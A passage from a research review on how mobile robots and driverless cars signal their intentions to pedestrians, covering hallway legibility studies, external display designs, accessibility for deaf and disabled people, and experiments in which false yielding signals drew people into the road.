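Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis also tested legible motion on people walking towards the robot. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long from room dividers in a University of Michigan laboratory. The robot, a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2, moved at no more than 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking speed.

In the first study, 45 people pretended to be factory inspectors. They walked back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end of the hallway while the robot came the other way, so each person met it head-on about 30 times. The robot used a different controller in each of five trials. All five controllers avoided collisions, but they differed in what they signalled:

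- **Social Momentum** exaggerated whichever passing side was already emerging from the two parties' movements.
- **Adaptive side** signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- **Fixed side** signalled a side chosen at random beforehand.
- **Destination** signalled which end of the hallway the robot was going to.
- **No signal** only avoided collisions and made progress.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales, and they also rated their workload. Motion-capture cameras tracked how they walked. The last two columns come from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

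| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Participants considered the robot significantly more competent with the two controllers that adapted to them than with any of the other three. The controller that signalled the robot's destination did worst, although its competence ratings were not significantly lower than those with no signal. A straight path down the hallway already showed the destination, so the robot hardly needed to move aside to signal it. Participants complained that the robot "ignored my location" and found it more mentally and physically demanding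 to work around than the adaptive versions.

The researchers measured smoothness mainly by average acceleration, since people who keep speeding up and slowing down are probably having trouble getting past the robot. Acceleration was significantly lower with all three passing-side controllers than with no signal, and highest when the robot signalled its destination. A second measure, unnecessary turning, showed no significant differences. With the fixed-side controller, people walked more smoothly but didn't rate the robot as more competent. One participant said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

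### Smoother walking and understanding

Participants also rated whether they could tell "quickly and accurately" where the robot was heading. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the five controllers, even though some controllers helped people walk more smoothly.

The wording of the question may partly explain the lack of a difference. The robot was always going to the other end of the hallway, and everyone must have known that after a few encounters. Asking which side it would pass on might have produced a difference, but the questionnaire didn't include that question. The study therefore has no direct evidence that people who walked more smoothly understood the robot better.

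In an added analysis meant to supply indirect evidence, Goyal and colleagues calculated at each moment how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted distance stayed above 80 centimetres until the two had passed. This happened 1.63 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, and 0.28 seconds before it with no signal. They interpret the longer time as a sign that people worked out the robot's intention earlier.

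But the predicted distance depends on both the robot and the person. If the robot moves aside early, the distance grows even if the person never sees it. The last column of the table shows that the robot did more of the avoiding under the controllers with the longest times, so at least part of the improvement came from the robot.

The fixed-side controller offers better evidence that people were reading the robot. Participants usually passed on one particular side, in 76% of encounters with no signal and 81% when the robot signalled its destination. When the robot chose a side at random, they did so only about half the time. They seem to have noticed which way the robot was going and given up their habit to accommodate it.

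Legible motion did affect people's behaviour, but this was coordination rather than oversight. In about half of those encounters, the robot signalled the wrong side by local custom, and people mostly went along with it.

### Walking while answering questions

The second study repeated the task with 45 new participants, who were distracted by listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone as they walked. The distraction worked, in that they reported about twice the mental demand and walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. They encountered three of the controllers: Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no signal.

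Their ratings of the three conditions did not differ significantly, but they accelerated significantly less under Social Momentum than with no signal. Acceleration was also lower with the adaptive side than with no signal, but not significantly. The researchers had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this. The benefit was about the same size in both studies.

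Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement in the corner of their eye without consciously working out what it means. This is plausible and would explain why people moved differently without rating the robot differently. Another possible explanation is that the robot got out of the way.

The conflict-resolution times may not measure how soon people understood the robot. They were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive side and 0.81 for no signal, all longer than in the first study. If longer times meant earlier understanding, people busy with a comprehension test would have understood the robot sooner than people in the first study, who were watching it. Slower walking and a robot that did more of the avoiding are more likely explanations for the longer times.

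The distraction was also milder than much of what happens on a street. A gong told participants when to set off, they knew that a robot was coming, and they had met it many times. The researchers acknowledge that, because the robot was slow, participants could probably concentrate on the questions without fearing a collision. Someone who doesn't know that a robot is nearby is much less certain to notice it, which is the first step towards oversight.

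### Changing lanes early

A robot can give people more time by reacting sooner. In *Look Further* (2026), Shiba, Obata and colleagues tested this at Woven by Toyota, which is developing a delivery robot for apartment buildings. The robot is 125 centimetres tall and travels at 0.4 metres per second. When it detects an oncoming person 8 metres away, it moves from the middle of the hallway to the left, the customary side in Japan.

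The researchers chose that distance after a pilot with ten people. Reactions at 2 or 4 metres felt abrupt, 6 metres felt uncomfortably close, and some people found a lane change at 10 metres confusing.

In the main study, 42 employees met the robot head-on in a mock hallway and at a blind corner. The robot either changed lanes early, kept a constant speed, slowed down within 1.2 metres of a person or stopped at that distance. In the head-on encounters, participants rated early lane changing as significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives, and as more polite than slowing down or keeping a constant speed, but they didn't walk any faster. At the blind corner, where the robot couldn't see them from 8 metres away, no behaviour was clearly best and many people barely noticed a difference.

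In the head-on tests, the robot already kept to the left side of the hallway in the three alternatives. Moving over therefore put it only 20 centimetres nearer the wall, which gave people a little more room, but it also showed them that the robot had reacted. One participant felt secure when the robot seemed to recognise them and worried when it didn't.

Moving over early is more useful for oversight than showing a destination, because it could expose a failure to detect someone. If a robot always moves over at 8 metres, pedestrians can take it as a warning when the robot stays in the middle. A person walking towards it would have about five seconds to react, compared with less than a second if the robot normally first reacted visibly at 1.2 metres.

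To notice that the robot hasn't detected them, a person would have to know that it normally changes lanes for people, which a stranger doesn't. The lane change can also reassure someone the robot hasn't detected. The software checks only whether anyone is in front of the robot within 8 metres, so if two people are approaching and it has detected only one, both will see it move over. Shiba and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice that a robot had failed to detect them.

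### How far ahead to signal

A faster robot has to give its cue from farther away. Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, tried to work out how much farther. They drove a delivery robot by remote control down a hallway towards 26 people, one at a time, at seven speeds from 1 to 7 miles per hour. Each person stood beside an open door and stepped through it when the robot felt too close. (The abstract gives the number of people as 11.) The average distance at which they moved followed this formula:

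distance in metres = 0.93 + 0.53 × speed in miles per hour

People wanted about 1.5 metres of distance from a robot moving at 1 mile per hour, which it covers in 3.3 seconds. At 5 miles per hour, the top speed of the Jersey City robots, they wanted 3.6 metres, but the robot covers that in only 1.6 seconds, so the extra distance did not make up for the extra speed. Their average rating of how safe they felt also fell, from 6.3 out of 7 at the lowest speed to 3.3 at 5 miles per hour.

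In a separate test, people watched videos of the same robot and pressed a button when they would have stepped aside. Their responses gave a different formula for the distance in metres, 4.34 + 0.65 × speed in miles per hour. At 5 miles per hour, the distance is 7.6 metres, more than twice the live result. The camera in the videos was moving towards the robot at a slow walking pace, while people in the live test were standing still. It is unclear which result is closer to the distance a real pedestrian needs.

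Song and colleagues propose using the formula to set the minimum distance at which a robot should signal. Even for this purpose, the distance looks too short. The formula describes when people decided to move in a test where the robot gave no signal, and anyone who needs a signal must notice and interpret it before then. The formula also gives an average, so many participants moved earlier. In the live test, participants had nothing to do except watch a robot they knew was coming.

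### Who the experiments left out

Participants were on average 22 years old in the first hallway study and 24 in the second, and both groups were fairly familiar with robotics. Many of Song and colleagues' participants were students at a technology-focused university, and the oldest of the three age groups in their live test was "above 28". The employees in Shiba and colleagues' study were mostly in their thirties and forties, and none were over 60. The researchers call for tests with children, older people and people with disabilities.

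Blind pedestrians, young children and older people may have trouble at different steps. A blind pedestrian won't notice a robot's early swerve unless they can hear it. A young child may see the swerve but not know what it means or what the robot should be doing. An older person may understand it but need more time to move.

Designers can add sound for people who can't see, but sound excludes people who can't hear it. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues had 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, cross a virtual street in front of a driverless car. The car used a light strip, alone or with text or a symbol, and in some trials it also announced that it was slowing down and that it had stopped.

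Only 9 of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the announcements. None of the four who used sign language could generally make out the words, though two noticed a sound. One of the others heard the message when the researchers replayed it through a headset after the test, so concentrating on the crossing may have been part of the reason they missed it, which could happen to hearing people too.

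Visual signals helped both groups. Participants took 7.1 seconds on average to step into the road when the car had no visual signal, and between 6.0 and 6.4 seconds when it had one. But eight people said they didn't understand the light on its own, and several had to guess. Text was clearer to most, though one deaf participant pointed out that English isn't the preferred language of some people who sign.

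Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for 4.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.32 for hearing participants. Xu and colleagues suspect they were more careful because they couldn't rely on sound, but age could also explain the difference, since they were on average 20 years older than the hearing group. Being more careful might make them better at noticing a car that behaves oddly.

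No single kind of signal suits everyone. Xu and colleagues summarise earlier research in which blind and partially sighted people preferred speech to other sounds, while people with intellectual disabilities did worse with sound alone than with visual signals or a combination. Their own participants often asked for several signals at once, but some worried about the noise if every vehicle on a busy street used speech.

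For wheelchair users, understanding the robot may not be enough. In the hallway studies, the person did more than three quarters of the avoiding, even with the most accommodating controller. Song and colleagues measured how long people could wait before stepping sideways through a door, but someone in a wheelchair can't step sideways. Shiba and colleagues used the width of a large man on foot, about 70 centimetres, to work out how much room their slower-reacting robots should leave. Of the earlier projects on driverless-car signals that Xu and colleagues describe, only one was designed for wheelchair users, and it worked with a single wheelchair user.

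## How driverless cars signal to people on the street

Pedestrians decide when to cross mainly by watching how cars move. They judge a car's distance and speed, and whether it is slowing down. They also look at its position, since a driver who stops well short of the line is offering to wait and one who creeps forward wants to go first. Waving, nodding and other explicit gestures are rare, as de Winter and Dodou point out in *External human–machine interfaces* (2022), and darkness or glare on the windscreen often hides the driver completely.

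A driverless car still gives all of these motion cues, but it has no driver's face for pedestrians to look at. In a car park study by Uttley and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou summarise, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. An online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues suggests that eye contact makes people more willing to cross if the car is slowing down or waiting. Eye contact had no effect when the car was far away, and it didn't persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off.

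A driver's face can also reveal a mistake. If a driver is looking at a phone, someone at the kerb can see that the driver probably hasn't noticed them. A driverless car gives no such warning. An external signal could provide one only by showing what the car has detected, but most of the signals researchers have tested show what the car will do or tell the pedestrian what to do.

### What a signal can tell a pedestrian

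De Winter and Dodou describe four things a car can communicate. It can show its status, its intent and what it has perceived, and it can help other people cooperate, for example by signalling to the driver behind that someone is crossing in front.

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested face-like displays on a car with a hidden driver. The designs in these University of Nottingham trials ranged from a single pupil to a face with short messages, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars may prove most helpful*. The message "I am giving way" signalled intent, while "I have seen you" reported a detection. If the second message did not appear, only people who knew to expect it could be warned, as with the robot that changes lanes early. Two people at the kerb might also each think that "you" meant them.

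The table below lists the main kinds of signal. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications, and the last column shows how many of them dealt with each kind.

| Kind of signal | What it can show | Where it fails | Publications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light bars and lamps | That the car is driving itself or is about to yield | People have to learn what the lights mean, and some mistake them for sensors | 163 |
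| Text and symbols on displays | Almost any short message | Text takes attention and a shared language, and symbols can mean different things in different cultures | 153 |
| Eyes and faces | Where the car's "attention" is, or that it is yielding | A sad face could refer to the car or to the pedestrian | 47 |
| Sounds | A warning or message to people who aren't looking | Street noise drowns them out, and many vehicles using them at once would be confusing | 44 |
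| Projections on the road | The car's path, or a crossing drawn in light | Bright light and bad weather make them hard to see | 37 |

Even the colour of a signal light is hard to choose. Designers often favour cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but people can confuse some shades of it with green.

### "Braking" or "walk"

A text display can describe the car or instruct the pedestrian. In *External human-machine interfaces*, Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) compared these two kinds of message by showing 103 engineering students pictures of a car with one of six messages on its bumper. The students pressed a key to say whether they could cross, and later rated each message from 0 to 10 for clarity.

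The instructions to pedestrians were rated highest, with DON'T WALK at 9.1 and WALK at 8.7, compared with 7.6 for DRIVING and 7.2 for BRAKING. GO (6.7) and STOP (5.8), which could refer to either the car or the pedestrian, were rated lowest. The researchers also measured how far the students agreed with one another, using twice the distance between the share of "yes" answers and 50%. A message that everyone interprets the same way scores 100%, and one that splits people evenly scores 0%. BRAKING and STOP scored lowest on this measure and also took the longest to answer.

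Most of the students took STOP as an order to themselves and stayed where they were. In an earlier online study by Fridman and colleagues, most people took it to mean that the car was stopping and that they could cross. The letters in that study were red, which may have reminded people of a brake light. Cars shouldn't display a word that pedestrians can read in both ways.

Reviewers nevertheless mostly recommend that cars describe their own behaviour instead of giving instructions. If a car displays WALK to one pedestrian, another may read it and step out in front of a different vehicle. Eisma and colleagues add that an instruction could have legal consequences if someone obeyed it and was hit. Their experiment also put descriptions at a disadvantage because it used still pictures, whereas on a street people would see the word BRAKING on a car that was slowing down.

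For oversight, the best reason to prefer signals that describe what the car is doing over signals that tell pedestrians what to do is that descriptions are easier to check. A pedestrian can compare BRAKING with the car's speed and see that something is wrong if they don't match. Checking WALK means checking the whole road, including lanes the car may be blocking from view. A pedestrian who follows WALK without doing this is relying on it too much, but would hardly need it after checking.

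### What the research agrees on

Tran and colleagues searched four databases in July 2025, then checked the reference lists of earlier reviews. They kept 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, of which 563 were mainly about external signals. Tran coded them by topic by hand, and the team compared the results with patents, concept cars, vehicles in service and regulations.

The original plan was to combine the experiments' results statistically, but the experiments measured things in such different ways that this would have been misleading. The findings on what the field agrees on come instead from the 55 reviews and taxonomies among the publications. "Consensus" here therefore means agreement among reviewers, many of whom must have drawn on the same experiments.

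The reviewers agree that pedestrians and driverless cars need some way to interact, and that messages should describe the vehicle and be easy to understand. They disagree about whether cars need external signals in addition to their motion, whether light, text or sound works best, and whether cars should show their intentions or what they have detected. Part of the disagreement comes from the study methods, since virtual-reality experiments tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes and hidden drivers produce more mixed results.

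Pedestrians feature in 424 of the review's publications, but cyclists feature in only 51. Only 14 focus on negative effects such as malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust, and only 10 focus on vehicles already operating on real roads. Other publications may also discuss failures, but this literature is much more useful for understanding coordination than oversight.

### Few designs reach the street

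Tran and colleagues found 29 concept designs for passenger cars, including an Audi laser that spelled "Stop!" on the road, Jaguar's artificial eyes and a car with a smile. They found only 10 external signalling approaches on cars in real use, most of them simple. The regulations they found cover even less, mainly lamps and their colours.

They describe this narrowing as a funnel and see it as healthy convergence. It may be, but it mostly shows which designs companies can build cheaply, keep working in the rain and get past regulators. Pedestrians may still not understand the designs that remain.

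Waymo's cars signal more than most. In 2020, Waymo fitted them with LED roof domes that display identifiers to help riders find their car. By 2023, the domes could also show yellow and green symbols to warn of crossing pedestrians or of passengers getting in and out, and messages to warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo has also added audio alerts for emergency workers and a melody that helps riders with low vision locate their car. In 2025, it added legally required reversing beeps.

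Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the motion of the car, as far as public documents show, and WeRide uses a conventional horn in keeping with local driving habits. Navya and Drive.ai experimented with text, symbols and emoji. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. (These descriptions date from 2025 or earlier, and the review's reliance on sources in English may have caused it to miss signals in China.)

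Many of these signals are for someone other than a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. Waymo's identifiers and melody help its customers, and its door messages help cyclists. The symbol for a crossing pedestrian comes closest to showing what the car has detected, because the car can't warn of someone it has missed, but the symbol doesn't show which pedestrian it refers to.

### Whether cars need external signals at all

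De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external signals and five in favour. The main argument against is that people already cross safely by watching how cars move, so they don't need signals. Sceptics also point to the lack of a standard. By mid-2019, researchers and companies had proposed about 70 designs, and nobody had worked out what a pedestrian should do when two cars show different messages. The third argument is that signals can distract or confuse people, or lead them to rely on the signals too much.

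One advantage of signals over motion is that they can announce a manoeuvre before it starts. De Winter helped run a virtual-reality experiment in which 28 people watched cars approach at 50 kilometres per hour and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Cars that were going to stop began braking 35 metres away. Some had no signal, and the others had front lights, a moving light bar, a smiley or the word WALK, which came on when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away.

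When a stopping car was 20 metres away, no more than 5 of the 28 felt safe if it had no signal or the signal was only just coming on. If the signal had come on at 50 or 35 metres, between 11 and 20 felt safe, depending on the design. The earliest signal helped most. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", since human drivers have no good way to announce that they are about to slow down. When a car kept going, the signals made no significant difference.

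At 50 kilometres per hour, a car takes about a second to cover the 15 metres between the earliest signal and the start of braking. During that second, it moves exactly like a car that isn't going to stop, so pedestrians can't check the signal against the car's movement. The signal saves them time by letting them act before the car brakes, but this is also when they are most exposed to a false signal. In another virtual-reality experiment, many pedestrians stepped into the road when a signal they had learned to trust was wrong.

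Supporters also argue that pedestrians often misread motion. Habibovic and Davidsson examined 56 crashes at European intersections between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists, and in 36 of them the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some had wrongly assumed the driver had seen them. A signal might have helped in some of these cases. But if a driverless car hadn't detected the person, nothing would prompt it to warn them, and a signal meant for someone else could make the misunderstanding worse.

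Making the car's motion more expressive is not an easy alternative. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animations of a car that moved sideways within its lane to signal that it would stop, much as a legible robot exaggerates its path. The effects were small, and few people seemed to understand the movement. Many thought that the car was steering around them, or that a driver had made an error or the hardware had failed. The exaggerated dot in the early experiments on legible motion also made some people suspect a fault.

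Tran and colleagues think the dispute is badly framed. They compare external signals to the sounds that help blind people at pedestrian crossings. Even organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about these sounds, but the argument eventually shifted to which crossings should have them and what they should sound like. A light that adds nothing at a junction with traffic signals might help in a car park, where it is often unclear who should go first. This approach is sensible, but finding out where signals help requires studies of particular places, which are rare.

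### Cars with hidden drivers

Researchers can test the sceptics' main claim on real streets without a driverless car. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) dressed a driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat. The driver could see out through thin black fabric and steer with the bottom of the wheel. The team fitted a Volkswagen e-Golf with sensors as props and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", then drove it at a crossing and a traffic circle on the Stanford campus. Their earlier paper, *Ghost driver* (2015), reports that the same disguise convinced more than 80% of participants that the car was driving itself.

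The 2016 study involved 67 people and a car with no external signals. On the first day, the car drove cautiously. On the second, it approached faster, stopped later and then briefly started moving again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers chose the second day's behaviour to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably.

People generally dealt with the car smoothly even though they could see no driver. This supports the sceptics, since people coordinated with the car using its motion alone. They had trouble only when it moved into the crossing in front of them. Few other studies on real streets have tested how pedestrians respond to a simulated detection failure, and this result suggests that they notice one when the car lurches suddenly at close range. By then, they could protect themselves but do little about the car. A failure to slow down would be less obvious.

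Later studies on real roads had similar findings about coordination. Moore and colleagues found that pedestrians usually crossed without noticing anything special about a seemingly driverless car, and hardly changed the way they walked. In a busy urban area, Cefkin and colleagues used a light strip on a car to show its intentions, but people interviewed afterwards said they hadn't noticed it. In a study by Shutko and colleagues, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a signal than when it didn't.

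People do look at such cars in some places. Li, Currano and colleagues observed 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands and found that they behaved differently around a car with a hidden driver (*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*). Groups looked at it for longer than people on their own did, although groups looked at an ordinary car for less time. Curiosity is a likely explanation. If so, people will probably look less as driverless cars become familiar, and so have fewer chances to notice when one goes wrong.

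The signals do better in opinion surveys than in observations of behaviour. Most of the people who had not noticed Cefkin and colleagues' light strip said they liked the idea of it. Forke and colleagues surveyed 30 pedestrians who had encountered an automated shuttle with a signal in real traffic. Seventeen called the signal necessary, and 16 said it had made the shuttle easier to understand or predict. Monzel and colleagues' study was a better test of everyday use, with front brake lights on 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff who gave their views reported positive experiences more often than negative ones (3.35 against 1.99 on a scale from 1, "never", to 5, "very often"). However, these staff met the same vehicles at work and had time to get used to them.

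On this evidence, the sceptics are right about routine crossings. Pedestrians manage without external signals and often don't see them. The studies provide much less evidence about ambiguous situations, where supporters expect signals to help most.

### One signal for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested an ambiguous situation in virtual reality with 40 people, who each took three roles. As pedestrians, they crossed a road. As drivers, they turned left at an intersection where every car had to wait for another, and as cyclists, they rode straight on past cars that were turning right. In half the trials, the driverless car had a cyan light band on all four sides that blinked when the car yielded. Some trials also had bystanders in view or other road users crossing the participant's path.

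People preferred the signal in every role. On average, it raised trust from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5 and perceived safety from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental demand fell from 10.2 to 7.8 out of 20.

Behaviour changed less consistently. Pedestrians didn't start crossing significantly sooner. Drivers entered the intersection 1.3 seconds earlier with the signal, but cyclists entered it 1.4 seconds later. The cyclists may have been waiting for the light, which some participants said came on too late to be useful. Colley and colleagues recommend starting it three to five seconds before the car arrives. That would make it more helpful, but people would again see a signal they couldn't yet check against the car's motion.

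The car in the study always yielded to participants, with or without the light. The signal made people trust the car more but didn't make it any more reliable. They may have trusted it too little without the signal, since it stopped every time. The study would have needed some cars that didn't yield to test whether the signal improved people's judgement or just made them more trusting.

Colley and colleagues say they didn't explain the signal because they wanted to see whether people would understand it intuitively. But the introductory text in their appendix told participants that the LED strip would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross". Pedestrians also read that one of the vehicles would stop for them. The study therefore shows that young adults like a light whose meaning they know, but not how someone who hadn't been told the meaning would interpret it. One participant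 said the blinking was pleasant but might need an explanation.

### Signals that people have to learn

An explanation can make a considerable difference. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction*, had 32 people aged 23 to 68 cross in front of a slow car in an underground car park in Japan. The car was a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius, with mirror film hiding the real driver. In some trials, a person in the right seat pretended to drive with a dummy steering wheel and waved the pedestrian across. In others, the right seat was empty.

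The external signal was the Japanese word *ugokimasen*, meaning the car won't move. The word appeared once the car had stopped, and it blinked twice before the car set off again. The researchers deliberately made the message slightly vague. For example, a pedestrian might think the car had broken down, and wouldn't know what the blinking meant.

Each person met the car five times in each of four conditions. Before the last condition, the researchers explained the message in writing, demonstrated it and answered questions. The table shows the share of trials in which people strongly agreed with each statement.

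| Condition | Easy to understand the car's intention | Easy to predict its behaviour | Trusted the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apparent human driver who gestured | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| No visible driver, no message | 23% | 18% | 21% |
| No visible driver, message | 54% | 43% | 39% |
| No visible driver, message, after instruction | 66% | 61% | 50% |

The message alone closed most of the gap between the driverless car and the car with an apparent driver. Instruction then significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood and could predict the driverless car, and their trust in it no longer differed significantly from their trust in the car with the apparent driver. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people had already encountered the car with the message five times before the instructed trials.

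Bystanders can learn what signals mean from experience, though they don't get a demonstration or a question session. In the button-pressing experiment, the lights and the smiley helped people feel safe sooner after a few rounds, while the word WALK helped from the first round. They saw the same signal repeatedly within a few minutes, on cars that always did what it indicated. A pedestrian in a city may see a Waymo dome in the morning and a Zoox light in the afternoon, and what they learn from one may not apply to the other.

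Liu and colleagues told participants only how the signal works when everything goes well. Participants had also heard, falsely, that the car had advanced sensors for detecting pedestrians; a person was driving it. As a result, their understanding and trust increased together, but they didn't learn what the car would look like if it had failed to detect them.

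## What pedestrians do when a signal is wrong

An experiment in which the signal always works can't show whether people would notice it failing. A few researchers have made signals fail on purpose, usually in virtual reality, where a collision can't injure anyone. They simulated faults and misunderstandings, not deliberate deception.

### A yielding light on a car that doesn't brake

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people aged 18 to 35 cross a simulated one-lane street 50 times each. They walked freely in a room at the University of Leeds with the street projected around them. In every trial, a driverless car came round a corner at 30 miles per hour. Participants knew that a pulsing white light band meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not stop.

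In the first 36 trials, the car yielded every time the light came on. In each set of 12, it yielded six times with the light on, yielded twice without it, and drove on four times without it. The light came on one second before the car started braking in one group and one second after in the other.

In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car didn't slow down. When it passed, just under three seconds later, 35% of participants were on the road. Some had set off as soon as the light came on and were more than a metre into the road, so the car hit them. Others started walking, saw that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back.

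This fits the definition of over-reliance, because the same people almost never entered the road when a car drove on without the light. A few reckless participants don't explain the result, because the researchers had already excluded seven people who often walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping, which left 53 participants.

The timing of the light made no significant difference to how many people stepped out. This is surprising because the group with the later light had only ever seen it on a car that was already slowing down. This car was still at full speed, which was a clue that something was wrong, but those who stepped out don't seem to have checked its speed.

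Kaleefathullah and colleagues repeated the failure in trial 50. This time nobody in the early-light group was on the road when the car passed, but some people in the late-light group were. The researchers suspect that the early-light group had learned to wait and see whether the car slowed down, while the late-light group had too little time between the light and the crossing to learn this.

Participants also rated their trust after every trial, on a scale from 1 to 10. Average trust was about 2 in the failure trials, and it rebounded as soon as the light worked again. It didn't recover completely in the early-light group, whose trust was significantly lower in the 12 trials after the first failure than in the 12 before. Both groups also entered the road later than before.

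The 35% shouldn't be read as a forecast for real streets. The researchers had made the light brighter because people in a pilot sometimes overlooked it, and the simulator had no sound. The simulated car also kept going when someone was in front of it, whereas a real driverless car might detect the person and brake. The experiment measured how many people a false signal drew into the road, not how many a real car would hit.

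A later study from the same laboratory found no significant effect of a false light. In *Crossing in the dark*, published in January 2026, Lee, Madigan and colleagues had 29 younger adults and 17 people aged 64 to 77 cross between two approaching cars, by day and by night. Participants knew that a pulsing cyan light meant the second car was yielding. At the end of both the daytime and night-time trials, the light came on but the car kept going.

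Several differences might explain the weaker result. Participants had seen the light work only eight times in the main trials before it first failed, compared with 18 times in the earlier study. The false light also appeared when the cars were three seconds apart, when most people chose not to cross anyway. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 33 of the 46 participants mentioned the car's speed and only five mentioned the light.

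The result is also imprecise. The best estimate from the published figures is that the false light multiplied the odds of crossing by 1.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 4.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the failure mainly affected younger people, but their evidence is a single collision with a younger participant.

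### How quickly people trust the signal again

The first experiment on this question was much smaller. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) had 18 people aged 18 to 80 meet a car 12 times in virtual reality. The car displayed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial. The car either drove on while showing the green figure or stopped while showing the yellow hand.

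None of the nine crossed, but this doesn't really conflict with the Leeds result, because only four or five of them saw the dangerous version, in which the car showed the green figure but drove on. If each of five people had a 35% chance of stepping out, there would still be a 12% chance that none of them did (0.65^5 ≈ 0.12).

Average ratings of trust, safety and confidence in the car fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. (The published significance tests don't establish this. They compare the two groups over all 12 trials, and the group that saw the error gave higher ratings on average.)

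The participants' later reports matter more for oversight. Holländer and colleagues asked them whether the car had behaved as expected, and only two of the nine who had seen an error answered no. Nobody told the experimenter that the car or its display had made a mistake. Those who saw the yellow hand on a stopped car said they had waited because of it. People can respond cautiously to an error without recognising it as one, and they are then unlikely to report it.

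Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, tested repeated errors by showing 19 younger and 17 older people videos of a car approaching through a car park. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would let the pedestrian cross an empty parking space. In the first 18 videos the light always matched the car's movements, and in the next 18 it was wrong six times.

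Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.75 at the start, 5.32 after the correct videos and 4.04 after the videos with errors. Calibrated trust would fall in this case, since the light had gone from always being right to being right two thirds of the time. Older people trusted the light more overall (5.17, against 4.29 for the younger group). Their ratings of the light's usefulness fell significantly less than the younger group's, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust fell.

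These were the opinions of people watching a screen. One of the two errors would not have put them in danger, because the car signalled that it was yielding but then drove straight past the parking space. Hensch and colleagues didn't measure trust after the light started working again, so the study can't show how long the loss lasts.

People may go back to following a signal while still reporting that they are wary of it. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), people watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would start to cross. After the car failed to yield, their trust fell sharply. Their crossing decisions soon returned to normal, but their trust took longer to recover.

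A quick recovery can be reasonable. At Leeds, the light had been right 18 times out of 19 by the end of the first failure trial. It was still good evidence that the car would stop, but not good enough to justify stepping out without looking.

The best-known example of people following a machine that has already failed comes from a simulated fire evacuation rather than a study of pedestrians. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. The robot had just guided half of the participants badly. All 26 still followed it during the alarm, even though they could have left the way they had come in.

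This result is striking, but only 13 people had seen the robot fail, and nothing had been at stake when it did. They may also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't put them in real danger. Smoke and an alarm gave them little time to think and few ways to check the robot's advice, whereas a pedestrian can compare a car's signal with its speed.

### When the light and the motion disagree

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, measured how people weigh a vehicle's movement against its light signals. They showed 149 people online videos of a small car or a bus approaching at 30 kilometres per hour. The vehicle either braked or kept its speed, and it had no light, a steady light that showed it was driving itself, or a pulsing light that meant it would yield. Each video stopped when the vehicle was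 11 metres away. Participants then rated how willing they were to cross, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Vehicle | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small car, braking | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Small car, not braking | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, braking | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus, not braking | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

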